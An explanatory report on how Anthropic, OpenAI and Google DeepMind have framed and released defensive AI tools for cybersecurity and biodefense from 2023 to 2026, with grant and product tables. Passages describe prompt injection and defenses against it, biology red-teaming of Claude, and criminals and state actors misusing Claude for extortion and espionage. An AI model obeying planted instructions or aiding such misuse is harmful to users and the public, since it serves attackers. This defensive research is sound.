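# Defensive AI at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: stated priorities and released tools, 2023 to 2026

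## What counts as a defensive tool, and when has it been shipped?

Defensive AI is the use of artificial intelligence to protect people and institutions against threats such as cyberattacks, epidemics and deceptive content. The threats need not involve AI, though much of the interest in the subject comes from the worry that AI will also help attackers. Since 2023, three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have said that AI should strengthen society's defenses, and they have offered tools, grants and access programs for that purpose. The companies can announce a research grant, a trial with a handful of companies or a product on open sale as help for defenders, so comparing their promises with their releases requires careful definitions.

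OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, a nonprofit foundation still controls its commercial arm, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also describes itself as a public benefit corporation. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to CBS News's *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models.

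Google has large security teams outside Google DeepMind that often build tools with it, so credit is harder to assign than at the other two companies. Big Sleep, an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) that hunts for unknown flaws in software, is joint work. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, credits it to Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, and adds that one of its most important finds started from a Google Threat Intelligence lead. CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws, began at Google DeepMind, which still updates it, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*. But Google Cloud sells it, partly in a package with products from Wiz, a security company that Google bought.

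### Defensive applications and safeguards

A defensive application is an AI tool or service that helps people outside the developer protect themselves against a threat. A safeguard is a measure that stops people from misusing the developer's own model. Developers tend to discuss both as safety, although the two are very different in biology.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a safeguard that monitors the company's products for suspicious biological requests. If an answer about a pathogen looks unsafe, the system blocks it and starts a review. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a defensive application. In 2026, OpenAI gave the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which works to speed up vaccine development, access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. Both measures concern dual-use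 knowledge, meaning knowledge that is useful for both protection and attack. For example, knowing how a virus infects cells could help someone block the infection or make it worse.

A filter in ChatGPT can stop only the harm that would have come through ChatGPT. It doesn't affect someone who uses another company's model or works from textbooks, and OpenAI warned that other organizations might not take the same precautions. A vaccine, by contrast, works wherever the outbreak came from. So a developer that only improved its filters would make its own product less dangerous but do little to strengthen society's other defenses.

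In biology, a medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug or diagnostic for use against a biological threat. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialized suppliers, and synthesis screening means checking those orders for dangerous sequences. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first organizations in OpenAI's biodefense program, works on screening by function, or what a sequence would do, since a newly designed sequence may not resemble anything on a list of known pathogens.

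Some security work falls outside both definitions. Walker notes that Google has used an AI system called FACADE since 2018 to detect insider threats, but FACADE protects Google and does not limit what anyone can do with a Google model.

In cybersecurity, safeguards can also interfere with defensive applications. A filter that blocks attack code will obstruct a tester who has permission to attack her own employer's network. Anthropic therefore loosens its filters for security professionals whose identity and work it has checked, as it explains in *Cyber Verification Program*. Everyone else can still use its ordinary models to review code or patch known problems. This kind of arrangement, in which vetted users get a more capable or less restricted model than the public does, is called trusted access. When those users are defenders, trusted access is a defensive application, even though it partly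 consists of loosening a safeguard.

### Six stages of release

A promise to help defenders can get as far as any of six stages.

- Announced: the developer has said that it will do something. In June 2025 OpenAI said that it was working out how to give vetted institutions access to its most helpful models for biology.
- Funded: the developer has committed money or credits. OpenAI set aside $1 million for its Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2023, to hand out in units of $10,000.
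- Tested privately: a few outsiders, chosen by the developer, try an early version. Aardvark, an agent that looks for software flaws, entered a private beta in October 2025, as OpenAI announced in *Introducing Aardvark*.
- Open to approved users: the developer decides who gets in. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not plan to release to the public, went to selected companies and software organizations in April 2026 under the program that the company introduced in *Project Glasswing* (2026).
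- Generally available: any customer can sign up without vetting. CodeMender comes close. Google Cloud opened it to customers in July 2026, although Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, presented it as a preview version.
- Shown to reduce harm: there is evidence that an attack failed, or that fewer people suffered from one, because of the tool. The best candidate is Big Sleep's discovery of a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, which according to Walker attackers were about to exploit.

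A company can fairly say that it has shipped a tool at any of the last three stages, and its labels don't make clear which one it means. OpenAI took GPT-Rosalind out of research preview in September 2026 and offered it worldwide, but only to organizations that qualify for its trusted-access program, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Codex Security, the successor to Aardvark, was easier to get even though it was still a research preview in fall 2026. OpenAI's help page *Codex Security* listed it as available to anyone with a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Anthropic released its comparable scanner to business customers as a beta, according to its announcement *Claude Security is now in public beta*. The scanner still had that label when the trade outlet SecurityWeek described it in August 2026.

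One product can also be at two release stages at once, so "shipped" is useful only alongside a statement of who could use what. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel write that ordinary customers run CodeMender on Google's generally available models, while only a small set of governments and trusted partners get a version with a specialized model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Claude Security customers can have Claude Mythos 5, a more restricted model, scan their code, but they receive only its findings and cannot prompt the model themselves.

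Funding totals need similar care because much of the support is in API credits, which let the recipient's software use the developer's models free or at a discount. Anthropic put up to $100 million in credits into Project Glasswing and donated $4 million in cash to open-source security organizations. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it later promised another $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI's 2023 grants could be credits, direct funding or "equivalents", so the $1 million total doesn't show how much was cash.

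Credits cannot be used to pay programmers or buy a rival's model, and the developer sets the price that determines how much use they buy. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). At those rates, $10,000 in credits buys 400 million input tokens or 80 million output tokens. At a higher list price, the same $10,000 would buy fewer. The developer's own cost is that of running its computers, which is presumably well below the list price. Credits can still be valuable to a project full of unchecked code, which may badly need a scan by a strong model, but someone then has to read the results, and that takes paid or donated time.

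### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

The vocabulary of software security is easiest to learn by following a single flaw. Suppose a volunteer, called the maintainer, looks after a small open-source program (one whose code anyone may read and reuse) that reads calendar invitations. Several mail programs include her code. One line of it copies an event's title into a space with room for 256 characters, without checking the title's length.

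The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. A title of 5,000 characters would spill over into neighboring memory, and an attacker who chose those characters carefully might get the mail program to run his own instructions. An invitation built to do this is an exploit, a working method of attack. Security researchers call the flaw a zero-day as long as the maintainer does not know about it, because she has had no days to fix it.

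An AI agent scans the code and flags two lines. The first is the real flaw. The second looks just like it, but another part of the program has already cut the title to 200 characters, so no invitation can cause trouble there. The second report is a false positive, and the maintainer loses an evening to it. Much of what the newer tools do is sort real flaws from false ones. OpenAI says Codex Security tries to reproduce a suspected flaw in an isolated environment before reporting it. CodeMender writes an exploit and runs it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment where it can do no damage. A successful exploit is strong evidence that the flaw is real, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it isn't, since the agent may have missed an exploit that works. The exploit is also as dual-use as anything in biology, because an attacker could use it unchanged.

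In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the maintainer and allows time for a repair before publishing anything. Finders often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that a maintainer cannot delay publication indefinitely. OpenAI has moved away from rigid deadlines, arguing that they put developers under pressure. This is easier on volunteers but removes one protection against maintainers who never answer. For unrepaired flaws found with Mythos Preview, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the text of each report. A hash doesn't reveal what the report says, but once the report is published, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written the report by the time it published the hash.

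The flaw will probably receive a CVE number, an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. The SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found, for example, is CVE-2025-6965. According to OpenAI, the catalog gained more than 40,000 entries in 2024. An entry does not show that the flaw was serious or that anyone has fixed it, so the number of CVEs is a poor measure of how much safer people are.

The maintainer then writes a patch that adds the missing length check. An AI tool may have drafted it, but with both Codex Security and CodeMender a human decides whether to accept it, partly because a careless patch can break something else. After she releases the new version, users of the mail programs are still exposed until each program's developer adopts it and the users install the update. A hospital that tests every update first might take months. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old code with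 the new and work out what the flaw was. One company could count this flaw as found, another as confirmed and a third as patched, all before the hospital has installed the update.

### Limits of the evidence

Most of the figures about these tools come from the companies that make them. In *Codex Security now in research preview*, OpenAI reported that its rate of false positives had fallen by more than 50 percent. A halving could mean a drop from 80 false alarms per 100 reports to 40, or from 10 to 5, a difference that would matter to a maintainer. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders cannot easily check this number because the details of a flaw stay secret, for good reason, until someone has repaired it. A company can therefore publish its total months before anyone else can examine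 the flaws it counts.

Evidence of reduced harm is the scarcest. The SQLite flaw is publicly documented, but Google is the only source for the claim that Big Sleep foiled an attack. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that the company refused to share any details of how it happened. Google may well be right. Outsiders have little to inspect when an attack never takes place, and a company that learns of one from secret intelligence has reasons to protect its source.

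A list of public releases misses any work the companies didn't announce, which might include help for a government agency under a confidential contract or a trial that failed and was dropped. The gap is probably wider in biodefense than in cybersecurity, because open-source security relies on public patches and public credit, while an agency preparing for a biological attack has strong reasons to keep its tools secret. A short list of releases is therefore weaker evidence of inactivity in biodefense than in cybersecurity.

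## Which threats did the developers say AI should defend against?

### The joint promises of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Google as a whole, so the commitments also cover Google DeepMind.

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has eight commitments, most of them about making the companies' own models safer. In the last, which deals most directly with defending society, the companies agreed to support work on AI that can help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change, the early detection of cancer and "combating cyber threats." They named no tool, budget or deadline. Cyber defense doesn't seem to have been the selling point, since the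 White House's shorter version of this commitment in its fact sheet kept cancer and climate change but dropped cyber threats.

Two other commitments also concern cybersecurity. In one, the companies promised to guard their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against hackers and disloyal employees, which protects the companies themselves. In the other, they promised to test whether their models could help someone find and exploit software flaws. According to the text, the same abilities could also be useful for defense and might be worth keeping in a system.

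The commitments include no such reminder for biology, which appears only as a risk to test for. The companies were to check whether a model makes it easier to design, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons. None of the eight commitments mentions AI that would detect an outbreak or speed up a vaccine. Biodefense could arguably count as one of society's greatest challenges, since the three examples given were not a complete list and one of them was medical. But the commitments don't name it, so a company that did nothing about it would not have broken them.

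To address deceptive content, the companies separately promised to develop ways for people to tell when AI had made a picture or recording. These would use watermarks (signals hidden in the content itself) or content provenance (information that shows where an item came from and whether AI made it). The companies would also build tools for checking whether an item came from their own systems. A newspaper could use such a tool defensively to examine a suspicious photograph, but the tool wouldn't help with a fake from another company's image generator. The promise didn't cover text, and it applied only to future models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Anthropic's models produced text, so the commitment required very little of Anthropic at the time.

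Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of the most advanced models. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, lists four aims: safety research, best practices for developers, sharing knowledge about risks, and support for applications that address society's greatest challenges. For the last aim, the founders repeated the White House examples word for word, including "combating cyber threats," but they left these applications out of the forum's three areas of work for the first year. Each company could still build defensive tools on its own. The forum's early plans were about making models safer, and one of its first projects was a public library of tests.

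### Anthropic

Anthropic's early safety strategy had little to do with defensive tools. *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) described two main dangers. Developers might build very capable systems that pursue goals harmful to people, and rapid progress might disrupt employment, the economy and the balance of power between countries. Anthropic's six research areas included reverse-engineering the computations inside a model, finding ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors, and studying AI's effects on society, but none was about helping outsiders defend themselves against hackers or disease. The document mentioned deliberate misuse mainly as one of the problems that would remain if AI turned out to be easy to control.

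Anthropic was worried mainly about models with the wrong goals, a threat that developers would naturally address first through training and testing. A hospital's network security matters more if the threat is a criminal using a capable model.

Anthropic took up the second kind of threat in July 2023, starting with biology. Over six months, it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful results out of a system. The experts used a version of the model without the public product's monitoring. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, though infrequently in most of the areas studied. Larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic thought the effect on a would-be attacker was probably small at the time, but worried that without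 countermeasures the danger could become real within two to three years.

The only countermeasures the company described were safeguards and ways to spread them. Changes in training helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, and filters made it harder to extract a long series of expert answers. The company wanted to share its findings with other developers and government agencies, and called for independent organizations to run similar tests. It didn't propose an AI tool for public health agencies or vaccine developers.

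Two years later Anthropic explained that biological weapons had been a major initial focus of its evaluations because the consequences could be so severe. This is about as close as the company came to ranking threats, but it was deciding what to test its models for. Its summary of the same article, which Anthropic dates to September 2025, describes evaluating biological risk and safeguarding against it. Anthropic treated nuclear risk similarly, working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on evaluations and mitigations. So Anthropic could consider a threat among the most serious without this leading to a defensive product.

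In *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025), Anthropic wrote that its models had not been very good at serious cybersecurity work until about a year before. It gave several reasons for thinking this had changed. Teams in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had used language models to search millions of lines of code and had found real flaws beyond those the organizers had planted. Anthropic had also caught a criminal using Claude to run a data extortion scheme that would once have needed a whole team. An operation with signs of Chinese state involvement had used Claude in espionage that targeted telecommunications infrastructure.

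Anthropic's own tests gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a set taken from hacking competitions, when it had ten attempts at each. A model Anthropic released in February 2025 solved 35.9 percent. In a test on real open-source projects, Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown flaws in 5 percent of the projects with one attempt and in more than 33 percent with 30 attempts. Repairs were harder, and only 15 percent of its patches matched the human-written ones. That figure is rough because there is often more than one correct way to fix a flaw and Claude itself did the grading.

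Anthropic concluded that AI that helps defenders would scale better than looking for criminals among its users, though it would keep doing that too. This was a change from its 2023 biology work, where it had relied on safeguards. A small team trained Sonnet 4.5 to find flaws, write patches and test simulated networks for weaknesses, and avoided skills that clearly favor attackers, such as writing malware. The two sets of skills overlap somewhat, because an attacker also needs to find a flaw before exploiting it. Anthropic made the improved model available but promised no money and set no deadlines for further work.

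In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to secure critical software. When it expanded the project, Anthropic said it hoped to give defenders a permanent advantage, and warned that other dual-use abilities would pose similar problems. It did not name biology in that warning, though biology is an obvious candidate.

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic (2026) launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which it described as a long-term commitment. It chose to start with critical infrastructure and open-source software. In critical infrastructure, it focused especially on operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment in power grids, water systems and transportation networks. Anthropic said it was worried that state-sponsored attackers had spent years gaining footholds in such systems so that they could disrupt them. Open-source maintainers often lack the time and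 money to check their code. Anthropic launched a program for each area the same day. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program supplies models, engineers and threat research to defenders, and OSS Scanner offers free, regular scans to open-source projects that sign up.

Anthropic acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company as saying that AI cannot fix many of the things that make infrastructure hard to defend. The infrastructure program began with a small group of providers to find out what works. Its partners include CrowdStrike, a large security company, and Dragos, which specializes in industrial systems. Johnson also reports that Anthropic had already offered models and technical support to more than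 half of the US states, though this does not show how many accepted.

### Google

Google made its main statement on defensive AI in February 2024, just before the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and security officials. Venables and Hansen (2024) launched the AI Cyber Defense Initiative in *How AI can strengthen digital security*. Both were senior Google security executives outside Google DeepMind. They argued that AI could reverse the "Defender's Dilemma," the old complaint that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time.

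The accompanying report, Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), breaks this dilemma into several disadvantages for defenders. Most organizations that attackers might target have no IT staff or security experts, so a small accounting firm has little hope of stopping a determined intruder. Large companies can hire experts, but they have more systems to watch and can receive more alerts than their staff can handle. Attackers can also find a flaw in common software and keep it secret for years. Google argues that AI could read code, sort alerts and draft repairs where defenders don't have enough people to do this work.

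Attackers can automate their work too. Google conceded that they would work just as hard and that success was "by no means assured." It recommended sharing security data so that defenders would have better models than attackers, and it opposed some regulation, such as limits on using AI in critical infrastructure. Google sells security products and would benefit from lighter rules, so its policy advice warrants some caution, though this doesn't make its description of the dilemma wrong.

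Google named adversaries more specifically than the White House commitments had. It expected China, Russia, North Korea and Iran to remain serious threats, along with criminals who use ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays). It also described propaganda with AI-generated pictures and video, and scams using imitated voices, including one that cost a Canadian couple $21,000.

Google reported that in early 2024 hackers were making only limited use of AI to break into systems, mainly to trick people, while propagandists were increasingly using AI-generated images and video. Google might have put more of the initiative into countering deceptive content if it had only wanted to respond to the AI-enabled attacks it was already seeing. But most of the problems in the report were much older than generative AI, and AI could help with them whether or not attackers adopted it.

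As part of the initiative, Google released Magika, which uses AI to identify file types, a basic step in detecting malicious software. Google already used the tool to protect Gmail and now made the code available to anyone. Venables and Hansen also announced $2 million in research grants and partnerships, and chose 17 startups for a support program. Google also planned to expand a $15 million training program, which it had already announced the year before, to all of Europe.

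In the same announcement, Google mentions more than $5 billion for European data centers between 2019 and the end of 2024. The data centers support a wide range of Google services, so the $5 billion is not a measure of spending on cyber defense. The $2 million is a much better guide to the new research funding, and it is a small sum for a company of Google's size.

A second statement from the same week, Google's *Working together to address AI risks and opportunities at MSC*, covers more threats: cyberattacks, election interference and deceptive AI content. Google planned short video ads in five European countries to teach people to recognize common manipulation techniques before they encountered them. It had also just joined the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that develops a standard record of how content is made and edited. Neither Munich statement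 mentions biological threats. Google's later security announcements, including Walker's 2025 post on Big Sleep and the introduction of CodeMender, were again about cybersecurity. Google DeepMind presented CodeMender in October 2025, and Google Cloud opened it to customers in 2026.

### OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI published 16 project ideas for its Cybersecurity Grant Program, which were more specific about cyber defense than the joint promises. In biology, OpenAI began by measuring the danger, as Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* includes the principle that a test should measure how much a model adds to what people could already do with existing resources. By June 2025, OpenAI was also working out how vetted institutions could use its biology models for defense, and it named biodefense as something to build before Anthropic or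 Google did.

According to VentureBeat's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI make AI security pledges ahead of Munich Security Conference*, OpenAI and Microsoft published research on how attackers were using ChatGPT a day before Google launched its initiative, and promised to support responsible use of AI. Such research mostly helps a developer remove attackers from its own service, though other companies can learn from the findings.

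The largest sum came from the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation would commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience," far more than Google's $2 million. OpenAI compared resilience to the security industry that grew up around the internet, which protects power grids, hospitals and banks. It didn't say how much of the money would go to resilience or which threats would come first.

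OpenAI published its fullest statement on cyber defense, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, on April 29, 2026. It described attackers who use AI to write convincing scam messages, look for targets, develop malware and avoid detection. It also pointed to recent ransomware attacks, disruption of infrastructure, and supply-chain compromises, in which an attacker tampers with software that many organizations rely on. OpenAI argued that attackers don't need the best models to do real harm, and that strong cyber abilities would almost certainly spread around the world anyway. On this view, defenders have limited time to get better tools than attackers, and withholding those tools from most defenders wastes that time.

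OpenAI therefore argued in the plan against giving powerful models to only "a very small number of approved partners." It didn't name a competitor, but Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing, with selected partners, three weeks earlier. OpenAI wanted wider access for defenders, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful models, rather than unrestricted release.

OpenAI grouped its measures under five "pillars", only some of which are defensive applications. One is to give defenders access to stronger models, and another is to help ordinary users protect themselves. OpenAI said that people were already sending ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month to ask whether something was a scam. A third pillar is cooperation with governments and other companies, partly through the Frontier Model Forum. The other two are protecting OpenAI's own models from theft and watching for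 misuse by its customers. These two may well be necessary if stronger models are to reach more people, but they shouldn't count as separate tools for defenders.

OpenAI said in the plan that it would expand its trusted-access program for cybersecurity and add security features for ChatGPT accounts "in the coming days." It did not commit a sum of money. It intended to work through security vendors and other intermediaries to help smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities, which often can't run such models themselves, but it gave no date for when that help would arrive.

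Within cybersecurity, OpenAI said it would favor companies whose work protects thousands or millions of other users, and that among the key sectors it would start with finance. A little over five months later, Anthropic's Cyber Mission started with infrastructure and open-source software. The two choices may be compatible, since banks also depend on electricity and open-source code.

### Order of mention and order of priority

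None of the three companies appears to have published a ranking of cyberattacks, biological threats and deceptive content as priorities for AI defense. Anthropic explained why it tested for biological weapons early, and OpenAI explained which cyber defenders it would help first. At Munich, Google discussed cyber defense before it discussed elections, but it didn't say elections mattered less.

The order of these lists is weak evidence of the developers' priorities. Cyber threats came last among the examples in the White House commitments, after climate change and cancer, yet most of the tools later released were for cyber defense. A statement that covers only cybersecurity is also weak evidence that the company ranked biology lower, because companies often publish separate plans for separate subjects. For instance, OpenAI's 2026 cyber plan leaves out biodefense, although the company was running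 a biodefense program that year.

Some statements commit the companies more firmly than others. The table lists the statements by year, and the order of threats within a row is not a ranking.

| Year | Company | Threats that AI should help defend against | What the company promised or released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together | Cyber threats; deceptive pictures and recordings | Support for research; labels and checking tools for their own models' content; no sum or date |
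| 2023 | OpenAI | Cyber threats | $1 million grant program |
| 2024 | Google | Cyberattacks; election interference; deceptive AI content | Magika; $2 million in research grants and partnerships |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Cyberattacks, including extortion and espionage | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extra training in defensive skills; no sum |
| 2025 | Google | Cyberattacks | Big Sleep; CodeMender |
| 2025 | OpenAI and its foundation | Biological threats; AI risks in general | Plans for vetted access to biology models; an unstated share of $25 billion |
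| 2026 | Google | Cyberattacks | CodeMender opened to Google Cloud customers |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Cyberattacks, scams and fraud; biological threats | Wider trusted access for cyber defenders "in the coming days"; a biodefense program |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Attacks on infrastructure, government systems and open-source software | Project Glasswing; Critical Infrastructure Defense Program; OSS Scanner |

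## Which of OpenAI's 2023 ideas for cyber defense were funded, and which became products?

When OpenAI opened its Cybersecurity Grant Program on June 1, 2023, it listed 16 project ideas for defensive AI. By late 2026 it had publicized grants that addressed seven of them at least in part. It had also released its own tools that clearly fit four of the 16 ideas, all of which concern writing, checking or repairing code. It offered products that partly cover another five.

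OpenAI presented the list to applicants as "general project ideas" and didn't say it would fund or build each one. If an idea was never funded or built, OpenAI didn't break a promise, and perhaps nobody sent in a good proposal for it. OpenAI was firmer about wanting advanced AI to benefit defenders "first and most" and wanting better ways to measure how good models are at security work. It strongly preferred practical tools and methods, asked grantees to share their results widely, and ruled out offensive-security projects.

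The $1 million fund could pay for at most 100 grants of $10,000, which was small even by OpenAI's standards. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, an entry in a grant directory, draws on the 2024 tax filing of OpenAI's nonprofit and lists grants of $950,000 each to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, for "superalignment," research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Each of those grants was nearly as large as the whole cyber fund.

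### The first grants

OpenAI received more than 600 applications in the first year of its Cybersecurity Grant Program. *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes eight of the projects OpenAI chose: five at universities, two at companies and one by an individual.

Four of the eight fit the list of ideas, some more closely than others. Researchers at Boston University were trying to make language models better at detecting and fixing flaws in code, which covers two of the ideas. Alvaro Cardenas's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was designing agents that respond to network intruders without waiting for a person. The group planned to compare agents built on large general-purpose models with agents that learn by trial and error, and to test whether the two kinds could work together, including on sorting threat information.

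Mithril Security built a proof of concept for confidential computing that runs AI models on GPUs inside a protected environment called a secure enclave. The goal was to show that customers could send data to an AI provider without exposing it to the provider's administrators. Mithril published the code and a technical paper.

Coguard, a startup, used AI to find mistakes in how people set up software. For example, connecting a database to the internet without a password leaves it exposed even if its code has no flaws. Existing checkers rely on fixed rules that go out of date. The project comes closest to OpenAI's idea of comparing an organization's security controls with compliance rules, although OpenAI's description of it doesn't mention compliance.

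The other four projects match nothing on the list:

- David Wagner's laboratory at Berkeley worked on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI system reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user.
- Adam Breuer's laboratory at Dartmouth looked for cheaper ways to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data by questioning the model.
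- A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) automated the decisions in red teaming and tested AI agents in hacking competitions. This seems close to the offensive work that the call excluded, though red teams attack with permission and in order to improve defenses.
- Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, the individual grantee, taught journalists, students and investigators of atrocity crimes to use language models, and gave them free tools.

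So half of the eight projects that OpenAI highlighted were not from its own list. Three of the eight, at Berkeley, Dartmouth and Mithril, protected AI systems or the data in them and did little for people who don't use AI. For example, a better defense against prompt injection helps a company whose AI agent reads its email, but not a water utility with old control software and no AI. Such work becomes more valuable as more organizations give tasks to agents, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to support it, since its own agents face prompt injection too.

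The Berkeley group published several defenses against prompt injection afterward. Sizhe Chen, Wagner and colleagues presented two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, at security conferences in 2025. StruQ puts the user's instructions and outside data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instructions channel. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) acknowledges support from OpenAI, Google, the National Science Foundation and others, but doesn't name this grant program. Three months later, Wang, Chen, Alkhudair and colleagues (2025) presented a filter that removes planted instructions before the model reads the data, in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*. They credited Google, Meta and other funders, but not OpenAI. *SecPO* (2026), a later defense that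 cites three of these methods, doesn't list OpenAI among its funders either. OpenAI's money may have helped an active group, but other funders were clearly important too.

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company had reviewed more than 1,000 applications to the program and funded 28 research projects. If the eight projects from 2024 are among the 28, OpenAI had funded another 20 without describing them in either review. The 2025 review says only that the company had learned from the program about prompt injection, secure code generation and autonomous defenses. Any of those 20 projects could have been about honeypots or another idea that appears not to have been pursued. The review gives no amounts, but even if OpenAI had spent the entire $1 million, the average project would have received about $36,000.

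In 2025, OpenAI named five priorities for new grant applications: patching software, keeping training data private, detecting and responding to advanced attackers, connecting AI to security tools, and making AI agents harder to attack. Two of the five again concern protecting AI systems themselves. OpenAI also introduced microgrants, which are small amounts of API credits for quick experiments.

OpenAI also helped security workers who had no research project. In 2024 it was giving many of them free ChatGPT Plus accounts, and it planned to add versions for teams and large organizations, starting with Uganda's research and education network.

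### The expansion of February 2026

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI committed $10 million to the program, ten times the original fund and this time entirely in API credits. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI asks for teams with a "proven track record" of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In its 2023 call, OpenAI had welcomed work on anything from malware to advice for ordinary users, without asking for a track record.

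OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names four security companies, Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, as the first recipients. Socket uses OpenAI's models to look for malicious packages, which are open-source code that attackers publish in the hope that programmers will build it into their own software. Semgrep (2026), which sells tools that check code, describes customers who already find more problems than they can act on. Calif and Trail of Bits pair the models with human experts on software flaws. Trail of Bits also became OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a program that repairs open-source software.

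There is a good case for this narrower focus, because a company that already scans thousands of packages can use a large amount of credits within days, while a doctoral student might need a year to find out whether an idea works. But the new terms favor problems that established teams already know how to work on, so someone with a promising honeypot design and no history of repairing flaws would have trouble qualifying.

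Credits for security vendors can also bring OpenAI business, because a company that builds its product around OpenAI's models may keep paying for them after the credits run out. But Semgrep's scanner also competes with OpenAI's Codex Security. *Codex Security CLI* (2026), an article on a programmer's blog, tests the two against each other.

The program may still support research. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* lets applicants request a full research grant or credits alone. It recommends small, well-executed projects and mentions "thousands of applications" in earlier rounds.

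### The 16 ideas and OpenAI's products

The table below compares each idea with the grants and with OpenAI's own releases. A grant is a match if its stated purpose includes the idea. It is a partial match if it covers a closely related task, or if OpenAI named the subject but not the grantee. A tool is a match if OpenAI built it, or one of its features, to do what the idea describes. It is a partial match if it does only some of that, or if it is a general product that OpenAI promotes for that use.

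Most of the evidence on products comes from OpenAI. Its *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* lists what the company offered in late November 2026. Many of these offerings are part of Daybreak, which groups security tools with approved access to less restricted models. OpenAI's *Daybreak* recommends these tools and models for finding and fixing flaws, testing systems with permission, and "defensive operations" (investigating threats, improving detections and supporting the response to an attack). *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which announced $1 billion in subsidized access, adds analyzing suspicious activity to these uses.

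OpenAI released two products on November 12, 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d'IA pour traquer les failles* (2026). One, Daybreak Defense Factory, analyzes flaws and prepares patches to reduce the backlog of unpatched flaws.

OpenAI also gives away skills, written instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular job. A public directory describes one, *security-best-practices*, as having a mode for writing secure-by-default code. AI Agents Directory's *Security Threat Model* (2026) describes another that drafts a threat model, an account of what attackers might want from a program, where they could get in and what the program trusts.

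| Idea from 2023 | Publicized grant | OpenAI's own tool | Stage in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect defenders' data to train security agents | None found | None found | None | OpenAI's 2025 review describes such work only for its own models |
| Detect and counter social engineering (tricking people) | None found | Partly: ChatGPT answers questions about suspected scams | Generally available | OpenAI's cyber plan of April 2026 |
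| Automate incident triage | Yes: Santa Cruz | Partly: Daybreak | Open to approved users | OpenAI's 2024 review; OpenAI's Daybreak page |
| Find security flaws in source code | Yes: Boston, Semgrep, Calif, Trail of Bits | Yes: Codex Security | Generally available, as a preview | OpenAI's list of recipients; OpenAI's help page |
| Assist network or device forensics | None found | Partly: Daybreak | Open to approved users | OpenAI's September 2026 announcement |
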